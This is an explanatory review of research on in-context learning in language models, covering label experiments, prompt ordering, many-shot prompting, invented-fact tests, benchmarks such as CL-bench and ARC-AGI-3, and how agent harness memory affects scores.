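Pan and colleagues combined both kinds of test in one study of 16 classification datasets. They compared correct labels with random ones to test task recognition, and with arbitrary ones to test task learning. They removed all instructions from the prompts with arbitrary labels.

Even the smallest models showed task recognition. With eight examples and random labels, models with 350 million weights beat guessing by about 5 to 10 points, and larger models and longer prompts hardly improved on this. Task learning depended on both model size and the number of examples. Small models gained little from extra examples with arbitrary labels, while the largest improved steadily. With 16 examples, GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight model OPT did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ordinary ones. The improvement was steeper for judging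 sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the models seemed to rely more on what they had learned in pretraining.

This explains most of the disagreement. Min and colleagues mainly tested models with up to 13 billion weights, using 16 demonstrations per prompt, and Pan and colleagues also found little difference between correct and random labels under those conditions. The difference grows with model size because scores keep rising only when the labels are correct.

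GPT-3 learned arbitrary labels well but did not follow reversed ones. These results are compatible, because a model that learns to label praise "1" only has to form a new association, while a model that learns to label it "negative" must also overcome an old one. Wei and colleagues tested this directly and found that models did better with unrelated labels than with reversed ones.

Size may not be the only limit on small models. Wang and colleagues found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that two small models combined adaptively outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights. Wei and colleagues described the ability to learn unfamiliar labels as emergent, meaning that it appears only in large enough models. Researchers later disputed whether other emergent abilities are really in-context learning.

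### What the answers reveal about the mechanism

Behaviour alone can rule out some explanations of in-context learning, such as pure task recognition. Wei and colleagues used equally many demonstrations of each class, so reversing every label changed only how inputs were paired with labels. The answers of text-davinci-002 also changed, which shows that the model used this pairing.

The same result is much weaker evidence about *how* the model used the pairing. A vote by the most similar examples, a regression on the model's internal features, and a Bayesian choice between two rules would all label praise "negative" after enough reversed reviews. The regression experiments could separate such methods because the researchers chose the numerical inputs and knew what each textbook method would predict. With a restaurant review, nobody knows in advance which features the model compares or how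 similar two reviews are by those features, so researchers need ablation and patching to find out.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A wrong answer may mean that the model could not learn the rule, applied a more familiar one instead, or did not recognise the required format. The same examples might also have worked in a different order.

### Order and wording

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. Depending on the order, the same model could score over 85 per cent or close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models' scores generally varied less with order, but not on every task. For the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 on separating subjective from objective sentences. Adding examples raised accuracy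 but did not reliably reduce the variation.

No order of the examples worked well for all models. One order gave 88.7 per cent with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the version half that size. The scores for the 24 orders had a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the 2.7-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3, so knowing the best order for one was almost useless for choosing one for the other.

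Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without any extra labelled data. They had the model write some new reviews, then classified these using each order in turn. If p_v is the share of reviews that receive label v, the score of an order is the entropy

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

An order of examples that makes the model call everything "positive" scores zero, and one that produces an even split scores log 2, or about 0.69. Picking high-scoring orders raised GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights from an average of 66.8 to 81.8 per cent on film reviews. The method assumes that the true classes are fairly balanced, and would pick poor orders if nearly all reviews really were positive.

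The order of examples still matters in some newer models, including Qwen3-4B, which Gao and Gao studied. *Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of order with the effect of which examples are chosen, and again reports that it is hard to find orders that work well in general. Neither result settles how sensitive the strongest models of 2026 are to order.

The wording around the examples mattered less in Min and colleagues' experiments. Prompts written by hand for each dataset did not always outperform minimal ones, and random labels lowered performance only slightly with either kind.

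### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Many models since GPT-3 can take in hundreds or thousands of demonstrations at once. Agarwal and colleagues tested prompts with this many demonstrations in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). According to de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), they found that more examples improved performance on problems with and without natural language, although their main results came from a single model.

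The gains can follow a simple pattern. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), which tested models on images, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples on nine of ten datasets:

accuracy ≈ a + b log n

Each doubling of n then adds about the same number of points, so going from 500 examples to 1,000 helps only about as much as going from 5 to 10. The pattern must break down eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. GPT-4o also improved on most of the datasets, but less steadily.

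Adding more examples to the prompt does not help with every task. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving with more examples at classifying dialogue, reasoning about dates and spotting translation errors. It did not improve at tracking seven objects as people swap them, or at working out who is telling the truth from a chain of statements. This is probably because a few examples already make the rules of these puzzles clear. The difficulty is in carrying out the steps without a mistake, and more examples do not help with that.

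### A strict definition of learning

De Wynter asked whether in-context learning meets a formal definition of learning. It comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner f sees labelled examples drawn from a distribution P. It then receives a new set of examples E, drawn from another distribution Q over the same kind of input. The learner has learned the task if, for every Q,

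Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where the error is the share of wrong answers and both ε and δ are below one half. In other words, the learner must very probably be nearly right wherever the new examples come from. De Wynter presents this as a restatement of the standard framework, but it is more demanding. PAC learning normally requires a low error on new examples from the *same* distribution as the training examples.

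The definition does not require a learner to store what it has learned in any particular way, so a model with fixed weights can meet it. Whether models actually do must be tested empirically. An earlier PAC analysis, *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023), made the definition depend on the model's pretraining distribution and concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

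De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine artificial tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations. Most of the inputs were strings of arbitrary symbols, so that knowledge of language would help little. De Wynter also made 5 per cent of the labels wrong on purpose, so a model that learned the rule perfectly would score about 95 per cent. The table shows the highest average across the models for any prompt, the highest score of a single model, and the best score from three conventional methods (decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network).

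| Task | Best average | Best single model | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Does the path visit every point of the graph once? | 89 | 93 | – |
| Is the vending machine's final balance right? | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 77 | 83 | – |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73 | 92 | 72 |
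| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63 | 70 | – |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16 | 20 | – |

Performance varied widely across tasks. A machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states can solve both the "abcabb" task and the maze task, but the best averages on the two tasks differ by 31 points. The comparison with conventional methods puts the language models at a disadvantage, because those methods trained on 2,000 examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompt contained.

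Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 demonstrations, well above the handful people associate with in-context learning. Some of the early improvement had nothing to do with the rule, because the extra examples first taught the models how to format their answers. De Wynter counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, and with two demonstrations and no instructions, the models averaged 9 per cent on a yes-or-no question about mazes. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent.

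De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy was low at first, but with enough demonstrations it came close to that of prompts with real instructions. Bayes' rule can explain this, because the instructions contribute one factor to the probability of an answer, while a hundred demonstrations contribute a hundred factors, which together can outweigh a misleading or meaningless instruction. But when random words also replaced the reasoning inside worked examples, average accuracy was only 23 per cent, largely because many answers had the wrong format.

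Lu and colleagues found that the order of demonstrations mattered when they compared individual prompts, usually with four examples. De Wynter found that shuffling the demonstrations had little effect on average across many tasks and longer prompts. Both results can hold because good and bad orders can cancel out in an average and still make a large difference to somebody using one particular prompt.

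De Wynter shifted the distribution of the test questions by changing the probabilities in the programs that generated them, moving in four steps away from the probabilities used for the demonstrations. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per step on average, or two to three points over the whole range. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), accuracy fell by 1.4 points per step, and for GPT-4o by 2.7 points per step, or about eleven in total. Chain of thought otherwise gave the best scores on four tasks. De Wynter concluded that models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt and often miss the relations that define the task.

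When every demonstration had the label "no", GPT-4o did at least as well on average as with both labels. Demonstrations without a "yes" can't show where the boundary between the two labels lies, so it is doubtful how much the models learned from the pairing of inputs with labels. Much of the accuracy probably came from the instructions, which described the task in most prompts.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one. The first claim is well supported, at least for a task like finding "abcabb", which the models solved almost perfectly. The stronger evidence against robustness is the large differences between similar tasks, since the changes in distribution had a small average effect. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but expected them to do better while remaining uneven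 and sensitive to changes in distribution. Written intermediate steps should help most on tasks like parity and maze-checking, so the scores in the table are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Examples for video models

Demonstrations also help models that generate video. Google DeepMind's *Video models are in-context learners* reports experiments on two such models, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, with their weights and design unchanged. Adding examples to the prompt improved performance over zero-shot prompting across a wide variety of formats. On many of the vision and reasoning tasks, errors fell steadily as the number of examples grew.

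On one controlled task, the researchers also had the model make several attempts and kept the best. Combining examples with repeated attempts reduced errors by more than the sum of their separate effects. For instance, if each alone removed 10 errors in a hundred, the two together would remove more than 20. In-context learning therefore also occurs outside text, which fits the experiments on small networks trained on images and number sequences. However, as in language models, a drop in errors alone does not show whether the model is learning a task or recognising it.

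*Unifying Video Tasks via Spatiotemporal Analogy* (2026) tests that distinction more directly with a model called VIGEO. The model receives a video before and after a transformation and has to apply the same transformation to a new video. It succeeded on 7 of 12 kinds of transformation held out of its training. One failure closely resembles task recognition in language models. The demonstration showed how to turn a video of distances into a map of motion, and the new video came with ordinary colour images as a hint. VIGEO produced the motion map or copied the colour video, depending on whether the hint appeared once or in every frame. The demonstration was the same both times, so the model must have taken the task from the format of the query.

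## Tests with new facts, languages and rules supplied in the prompt

Invented material makes it easier to rule out task recognition, because a model can't have learned a fact from its training text if someone made it up afterwards. It also lets researchers compare in-context learning directly with fine-tuning. They can put the same new content in a model's prompt or train the model on it, then ask questions whose answers follow from the content but don't appear in it.

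### Invented facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made this comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of their datasets came from earlier work on the "reversal curse", the tendency of models fine-tuned on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". The dataset has 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". Her name always comes before the description in training, but in the test the model is given only the description and has to rank her name above three others.

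With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, although guessing would have given 25 per cent. A score below chance means that training did more than fail to teach the reversed fact. The fine-tuned model always preferred the names of other celebrities, which it had been required to produce in training.

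The way models are trained offers a plausible explanation. Predicting the next token in a sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington" adjusts the weights so that the model recalls the film when given the name, but not the name when given the film. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can match either half and retrieve the other.

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller when the facts were about nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which implies that glon are less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the words were the problem, so they gave the fictional celebrities nonsense names, and the model's accuracy with the dataset in its prompt dropped considerably. The prompt was much better than fine-tuning on simple deductions. For instance, given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all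 troff are yomp. Fine-tuning still did better than chance, perhaps because some of these deductions can be guessed from which words go together.

The largest dataset kept real relations among 110 categories of animals and objects but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. The facts were spread over 2,200 short articles, but the prompt included only about an eighth of them because longer prompts made the model's answers worse. With these articles in its prompt, the model still did better than the fine-tuned model on reversals and deductions. Neither method did well when the articles gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else from that.

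Two results from this dataset go against the general pattern. Fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversals, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on the fact that eagles have wings, which makes "eagles are a type of bird" more likely. On some questions, including deductions, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash with eight billion weights did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The advantage of putting the articles in the prompt therefore depends on how well the model can use them.

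A preliminary experiment used an invented procedure instead of facts. "Derivatoids" look like derivatives in calculus but follow different rules: c·xᵉ becomes (c + e)·xᵉ⁺², so 3x⁴ becomes 7x⁶, whereas its true derivative is 12x³. The sine function becomes "meep". With few examples, demonstrations in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, but adding more demonstrations changed little, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Both methods did about as well on new combinations of familiar rules as on combinations that appeared in the examples.

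### Moving the benefit into the weights

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to make fine-tuning generalise better. Before training, they had a language model write inferences from the data in its prompt. For single sentences, it wrote rephrasings and reversals. For whole articles, the prompt also included all the other articles, and the model wrote conclusions that linked them. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences gave a near-perfect score on the celebrity test and beat putting the data in the prompt on many of the other tests.

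The added text contains no new information, since all of it should follow from the original facts, but it makes those facts easier for the trained model to use. However, the method needs some foresight. The instructions for single sentences included examples of reversals, one of the kinds of inference on the test, so part of the improvement came from the researchers knowing what to prepare for.

Another way to combine the two is to include helpful text in the prompt during training. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) tests this on an artificial translation task with five steps. Each step moves every character one place to the left, with the first going to the end, and then replaces the characters two at a time according to a phrasebook. For example, "ABCD" first becomes "BCDA", and the phrasebook then supplies new pairs for "BC" and "DA".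 With eight characters per alphabet, each phrasebook has 64 entries, so all five have only 320. But each character of the final output depends on ten characters of the input, which can occur in about a billion combinations. This makes the rules very hard to work out from inputs and outputs alone, although anyone with the phrasebooks can look up the replacements.

Zhu and colleagues first taught the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to translate using phrasebooks in its prompt, with different random phrasebooks each time. They then fixed one set of phrasebooks and trained the model on translations made with it. They put the relevant entries in the prompt, leaving some out at random, and computed the loss only on the translation, so the model never had to predict the entries. The model needed about a tenth as many examples as ordinary fine-tuning to learn the translation, and afterwards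 it could translate without a phrasebook.

Leaving entries out of the prompt was essential because the model stored an entry in its weights only if its absence raised the loss. It did not store entries that were always in the prompt. The method also failed on a model that had not first learned to use phrasebooks in its prompt. In this experiment, the ability to learn in context came first and made learning in the weights faster.

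### Learning a formal language from examples

Tests with invented facts still rely on English grammar and on a model's experience of reasoning in English. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) removes both by using formal languages, sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one of these languages, the smallest pieces are short runs of digits. One kind is "31" or "123", another is "65" or "645", and a third is "87" or "987". Higher-level rules determine which orders of pieces are allowed, so "318765" and "876531" are both allowed blocks. A complete string has 15 or 24 pieces.

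The models received example strings and no instructions. To test them, the researchers made one small edit to a correct string, such as changing a digit, so that it broke the rules. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct string a lower loss than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC compares fine-tuned and prompted models more fairly than raw loss does, because the two have different weights and inputs.

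All 18 open models, which had between 0.5 and 13 billion weights, scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, for instance 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, their scores varied much more. The Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78, while Llama 3 averaged 0.59, not far above guessing. Newer or larger models did not always score higher, and Llama-2-7B did better than Llama-3.1-8B. When both methods used the same number of strings, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models and about the same in a few.

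Ghosh and colleagues next tested the models on related languages with one to five of the rules changed. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and the two methods performed about equally. Both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

That result is easy to misread because the training strings contain no information about the new rules. Even a learner that had mastered the original language could do well only to the extent that the two languages overlap. Lampinen and colleagues also tested reversals and deductions that were not in the training data, but those answers followed from what the model had read. The two studies are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning is better for learning the regularities of a large set of similar strings, while prompting is better for using a stated fact in a way the model did not practise in training.

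The comparison also gave fine-tuning up to 50 passes through the strings, and the researchers kept the best one. Repeating the examples in the prompt lowered the scores. Qwen-2.5-7B learned worst from strings in its prompt when the language used tokens that were rare in its pretraining data, even though the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning was much less affected. Nonsense names had a similar effect on Gemini, so unfamiliar symbols seem to add difficulty beyond that of the rules themselves. None of the 18 models in the comparison had been trained to follow instructions, and all were small by current standards.

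### Translating Kalamang with a grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and it is almost absent from the internet, but the linguist Eline Visser has written a detailed grammar of it. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built a test around her book in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. A model receives parts of the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and has to translate new sentences.

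The test scored translations with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The best scores from models of the time were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. A few months later, Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in the whole book at once. Google reported in 2024 that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content.

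Many people took this as evidence that a model can learn to use a language by reading an explanation of it. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this interpretation in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* A grammar book contains both explanations and many example sentences with translations. When the researchers separated the two, they found that nearly all of the improvement came from the example sentences. Results were much the same for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on the sentence pairs did about as well as a large language model given the book.

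The Kalamang result is real, but it shows a narrower ability than it first seemed to. The model could find words and phrases in the examples and recombine them for new sentences, but it made little use of the explanations of Kalamang grammar. The chrF score may somewhat exaggerate how little the grammar helped. It gives little credit for correct grammar, because a translation with the right words in the wrong order still shares most of its short character sequences with the reference. Aycock and colleagues did find that grammatical information helped with more linguistic tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed. Meta later used the Kalamang test to check how well its Llama 4 models handled long prompts.

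### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a much broader test, CL-bench, in February. Specialists wrote 500 long texts (contexts) and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. For example, a context might describe the legal system of an invented country, including precedents, and its tasks might be cases to decide. Other contexts are manuals for new products, rules of new games or tables of experimental results. To keep the answers out of the models' training data, the specialists invented material, altered real material or used very obscure sources. Each context, with its tasks and scoring criteria, took about 20 hours of work.

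The context averages about 10,000 tokens and contains everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to search or act to get information. Dou and colleagues call the ability they test "context learning" and distinguish it from in-context learning, by which they mean picking up simple patterns from demonstrations. Under the broad definition in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, context learning is a demanding case of in-context learning. The context supplies new knowledge, but the model reasons about it with abilities it already has.

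Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 per cent of 1,000 sampled tasks, a figure from the original study that *ContextGuard* (2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, reports. With the contexts, it solved 23.7 per cent, the best result of the ten models tested. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of these models solved.

| Model | All tasks | Domain knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
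|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |
| Average of all ten | 17.2 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 11.8 |

Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do at the end of 2026. The scores also understate how much the models got right, because each CL-bench task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average and an answer that fails one of them counts as a failure. A model that met each criterion with a probability of 92 per cent, independently of the others, would pass all 17 criteria of a typical task only 0.92¹⁷ ≈ 24 per cent of the time. Real failures aren't independent, but a score of 24 per cent is compatible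 with answers that are mostly right. *ContextGuard* likewise points out that a model may follow the main line of reasoning correctly but fail on a few scattered requirements.

The grading adds some uncertainty too. GPT-5.1 marked all the answers, including its own. Its marks agreed with those of two other models more than 90 per cent of the time, and human checkers found it over 90 per cent accurate on a sample of 100 answers. That is good for automatic grading, but an error rate of several per cent matters when most models score between 13 and 18 per cent.

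### Finding laws and following them

In the first three categories, the model has to apply rules or facts given in the context. In the fourth, it has to find a pattern in data or work out what happens in a simulated environment, and the average score was about six points lower. Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at inducing laws than at applying them.

Their more detailed results only partly support that. On the tasks with experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9 per cent, both higher than their scores on the whole benchmark. The other two groups lowered the average. GPT-5.1 solved 16.8 per cent of the tasks with observational records, and most models scored below 11 per cent in the simulated environments. This category also had the longest contexts, averaging 16,700 tokens, and every model did worse with longer inputs. Finding laws in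 data may therefore not be the main reason the category is hard.

Differences within the other categories were at least as large. All ten models solved over 29 per cent of the tasks that required looking up and applying regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. On invented mathematical systems, most models scored below 15 per cent. Giving legal advice from a complicated set of facts was also much harder than applying regulations, and Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on it. The models did best when they only had to find and apply a written rule.

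Most requirements in CL-bench seem to be written down. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements to their source and found that 71.6 per cent were stated explicitly in the task or its context, while only 2 per cent had to be gathered from examples. CL-bench therefore mainly tests whether a model can take in a long set of new instructions and facts and obey all of them. It is a much weaker test of whether a model can work out an unstated rule from demonstrations, which the "plim" and "dask" reviews require.

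### What the models got wrong

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and a single answer could have several faults. Depending on the model, 55 to 66 per cent of failed answers ignored something relevant in the context, and 60 to 66 per cent used something from it wrongly. Between 33 and 46 per cent broke a formatting rule. Refusals were rare. The better models ignored less of the context but misused it about as often as the weaker ones.

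In a typical failure, Gemini 3 Pro was given the software manual for a drone delivery service. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and wanted to skip the safety checks with a made-up command. The model correctly identified that the command was not in the manual and refused to use it. But the safe alternative it offered left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria.

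These failures could have happened because evidence from the prompt had too little influence on the answer, as Chen and colleagues found in smaller models, but nobody can tell from the answers alone.

More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2 per cent of tasks at its low reasoning setting and 23.7 per cent at its high one, while GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse on several kinds of task. Reorganising the context helped one model more. *From Context to Skills* (2026) used a language model to turn each context into a set of written skills through repeated rounds of practice, then gave those skills to GPT-4.1 when it answered. GPT-4.1's score rose from 11.1 to 16.5 per cent, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's score without such skills. This suggests that GPT-4.1 had the ability to do some of these tasks but couldn't extract the necessary information from the raw text. But *Agentic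 Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* compared twelve existing methods and found that they did little better than giving the model the full context.

A companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses messier material from everyday life, such as four months of bank statements in which the model has to find the largest recurring waste of money. Here too, models scored close to zero without the context. With repeated attempts, the share of tasks solved at least once rose little after about eight tries, and the share solved every time fell steeply. The paper concludes that models fail because they have difficulty learning from the context, not because they get too few attempts. A model that solves a task on some attempts and fails it on others can evidently learn what it needs from the text, but not reliably.

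### Training briefly on the prompt's own examples

If a model fails to get everything out of its prompt, one option is to train it on the prompt. This is called test-time training. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to few-shot tasks in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. The four restaurant reviews show how it works. Each review in turn becomes the question, with the other three as demonstrations, which makes four practice prompts with known answers. Gradient descent then lowers the loss

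L(θ) = −Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | D₋ⱼ, xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the review taken out, yⱼ its label and D₋ⱼ the remaining demonstrations. The weights θ change slightly, usually through a small LoRA correction. The model then answers the real question with all four demonstrations in its prompt, after which the software discards the correction and restores the original weights.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues tried test-time training on the ARC grid puzzles. A model with eight billion weights reached 53 per cent on the public validation set. In the best case, test-time training gave about six times the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on such puzzles but not trained on the specific puzzle it was solving. On BIG-Bench Hard, it improved on ordinary demonstrations by 7.3 percentage points. Much stronger models now exist, but the comparison between training on examples and only putting them in the prompt is still informative.

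As with Context Tuning, which trains only a prefix, the extra training seems to have used information that a single pass through the demonstrations missed. But this explains only part of the improvement on ARC, because the researchers also made extra practice puzzles by rotating and flipping the grids. This added the outside knowledge that most of the rules still hold when the whole puzzle is rotated or flipped.

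Context Tuning did equally well on both tests with the weights fixed, so the weights don't have to change. Both methods process the examples many times and check the results against the known answers. A model that reasons at length could in principle do the same in words, by proposing a rule, trying it on each demonstration and revising it when it fails. The small effect of extra reasoning on CL-bench is only weak evidence against this, because most CL-bench tasks supply no worked examples for checking a rule.

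Test-time training, at least in this form, doesn't give a model lasting skills either, because the model has to train again the next time it meets the same kind of puzzle. Keeping the weight changes would solve that problem, but Lampinen and colleagues found that models often use information stored in their weights less flexibly than information in the prompt.

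## Tests of learning through repeated attempts

A model with fixed weights can still use a lesson from one attempt in the next if software stores the lesson as text and puts it back in the prompt. AI agents work this way. An agent is a language model inside a program, called a harness, that carries out the action in each of the model's replies, adds the result to the context and prompts the model for another action. CL-bench gave models everything they needed in one long text, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to discover information by acting and then remember it.

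### Memory outside the weights

The simplest memory is the context, where the harness keeps every action and its result. When a long task fills the context, the harness can delete the oldest messages (rolling truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). Many harnesses also let the agent write notes to a file and read them later.

Suppose an agent sorts thousands of restaurant reviews and is told after each one whether its label was right. Truncation would eventually delete the reviews from which it learned what "plim" means. A note reading "plim = favourable" would take up almost no space and be enough for most later reviews. But a note keeps only what the agent chooses to write down. If the customer wanted sarcastic praise labelled "dask" and the agent left that out, it would have to relearn the rule from its mistakes. A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one, because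 the agent may reread it before every later decision.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games for testing how agents handle unfamiliar situations. On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided games that resembled existing ones.

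The scoring follows François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent's score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. Taking twice as many actions as the human therefore earns 25 per cent, and ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves.

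The human baseline is hard to match because h is roughly the median among people who completed the level, which excludes everyone who got stuck. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the 25 public games.

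In March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the 55 private games used for testing such models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent. A model that finished only the first level of every game would have scored 6.7 per cent at human speed and about 0.3 per cent at a fifth of human speed, the slowest the foundation allowed. With scores as low as those in March, the models could have finished some easy levels slowly, but very little else.

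ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two slightly later models failed, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Both often mistook a new game for one they knew from training, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following the familiar game's rules. This resembles task recognition where the game required task learning. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level happened to be solvable despite the mistake. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept its theory and never recovered.

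### The same weights with more memory

OpenAI noticed that the harness made the games harder to learn. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its earlier moves and brief comments on them but not the plans behind them. Once the context passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used compaction when the context filled up. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

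ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The provider set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses its developer's compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives that model's results from September 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest scores. All the figures are percentages, and all but those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the private games.

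| Model | Standard set-up | Provider set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different reasoning settings, but at the highest setting the gap was still 36 points (62.7 against 98.6). The weights were identical, so the gap comes from what the harness kept. A model can work out the rules of a game and then lose them once they are no longer in its prompt, just as it loses "plim" and "dask" when the four reviews are removed.

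Extra reasoning partly made up for missing memory. In the standard set-up, Astra's score rose from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, presumably because the model had to reconstruct so much on each turn. In the provider set-up, effort made hardly any difference. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the provider set-up, compared with 35.2 per cent in the standard one. There can have been little hidden reasoning to preserve with reasoning off, so a better record of the game probably accounts for much of the provider set-up's advantage.

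Some of the gap may also arise because OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning retained, so a harness that discards it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. A model can do well with little more than its own notes, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it scored 81.2 per cent.

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In a game about mechanisms of adjustable length, it invented a shorthand and wrote a three-move plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". When the researchers let it run code, it wrote programs for each game, such as a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat and moving guards. Such code is also a form of memory, and the agent can check it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues made this the basis of their harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the game's rules as a program, compares the program's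 predictions with what has happened so far, and uses the program to plan. NVIDIA (2026) reports that another agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent. According to Faisal, the system in the winning research paper of the foundation's 2026 competition gave a model its complete history in the game and let it search that history with code.

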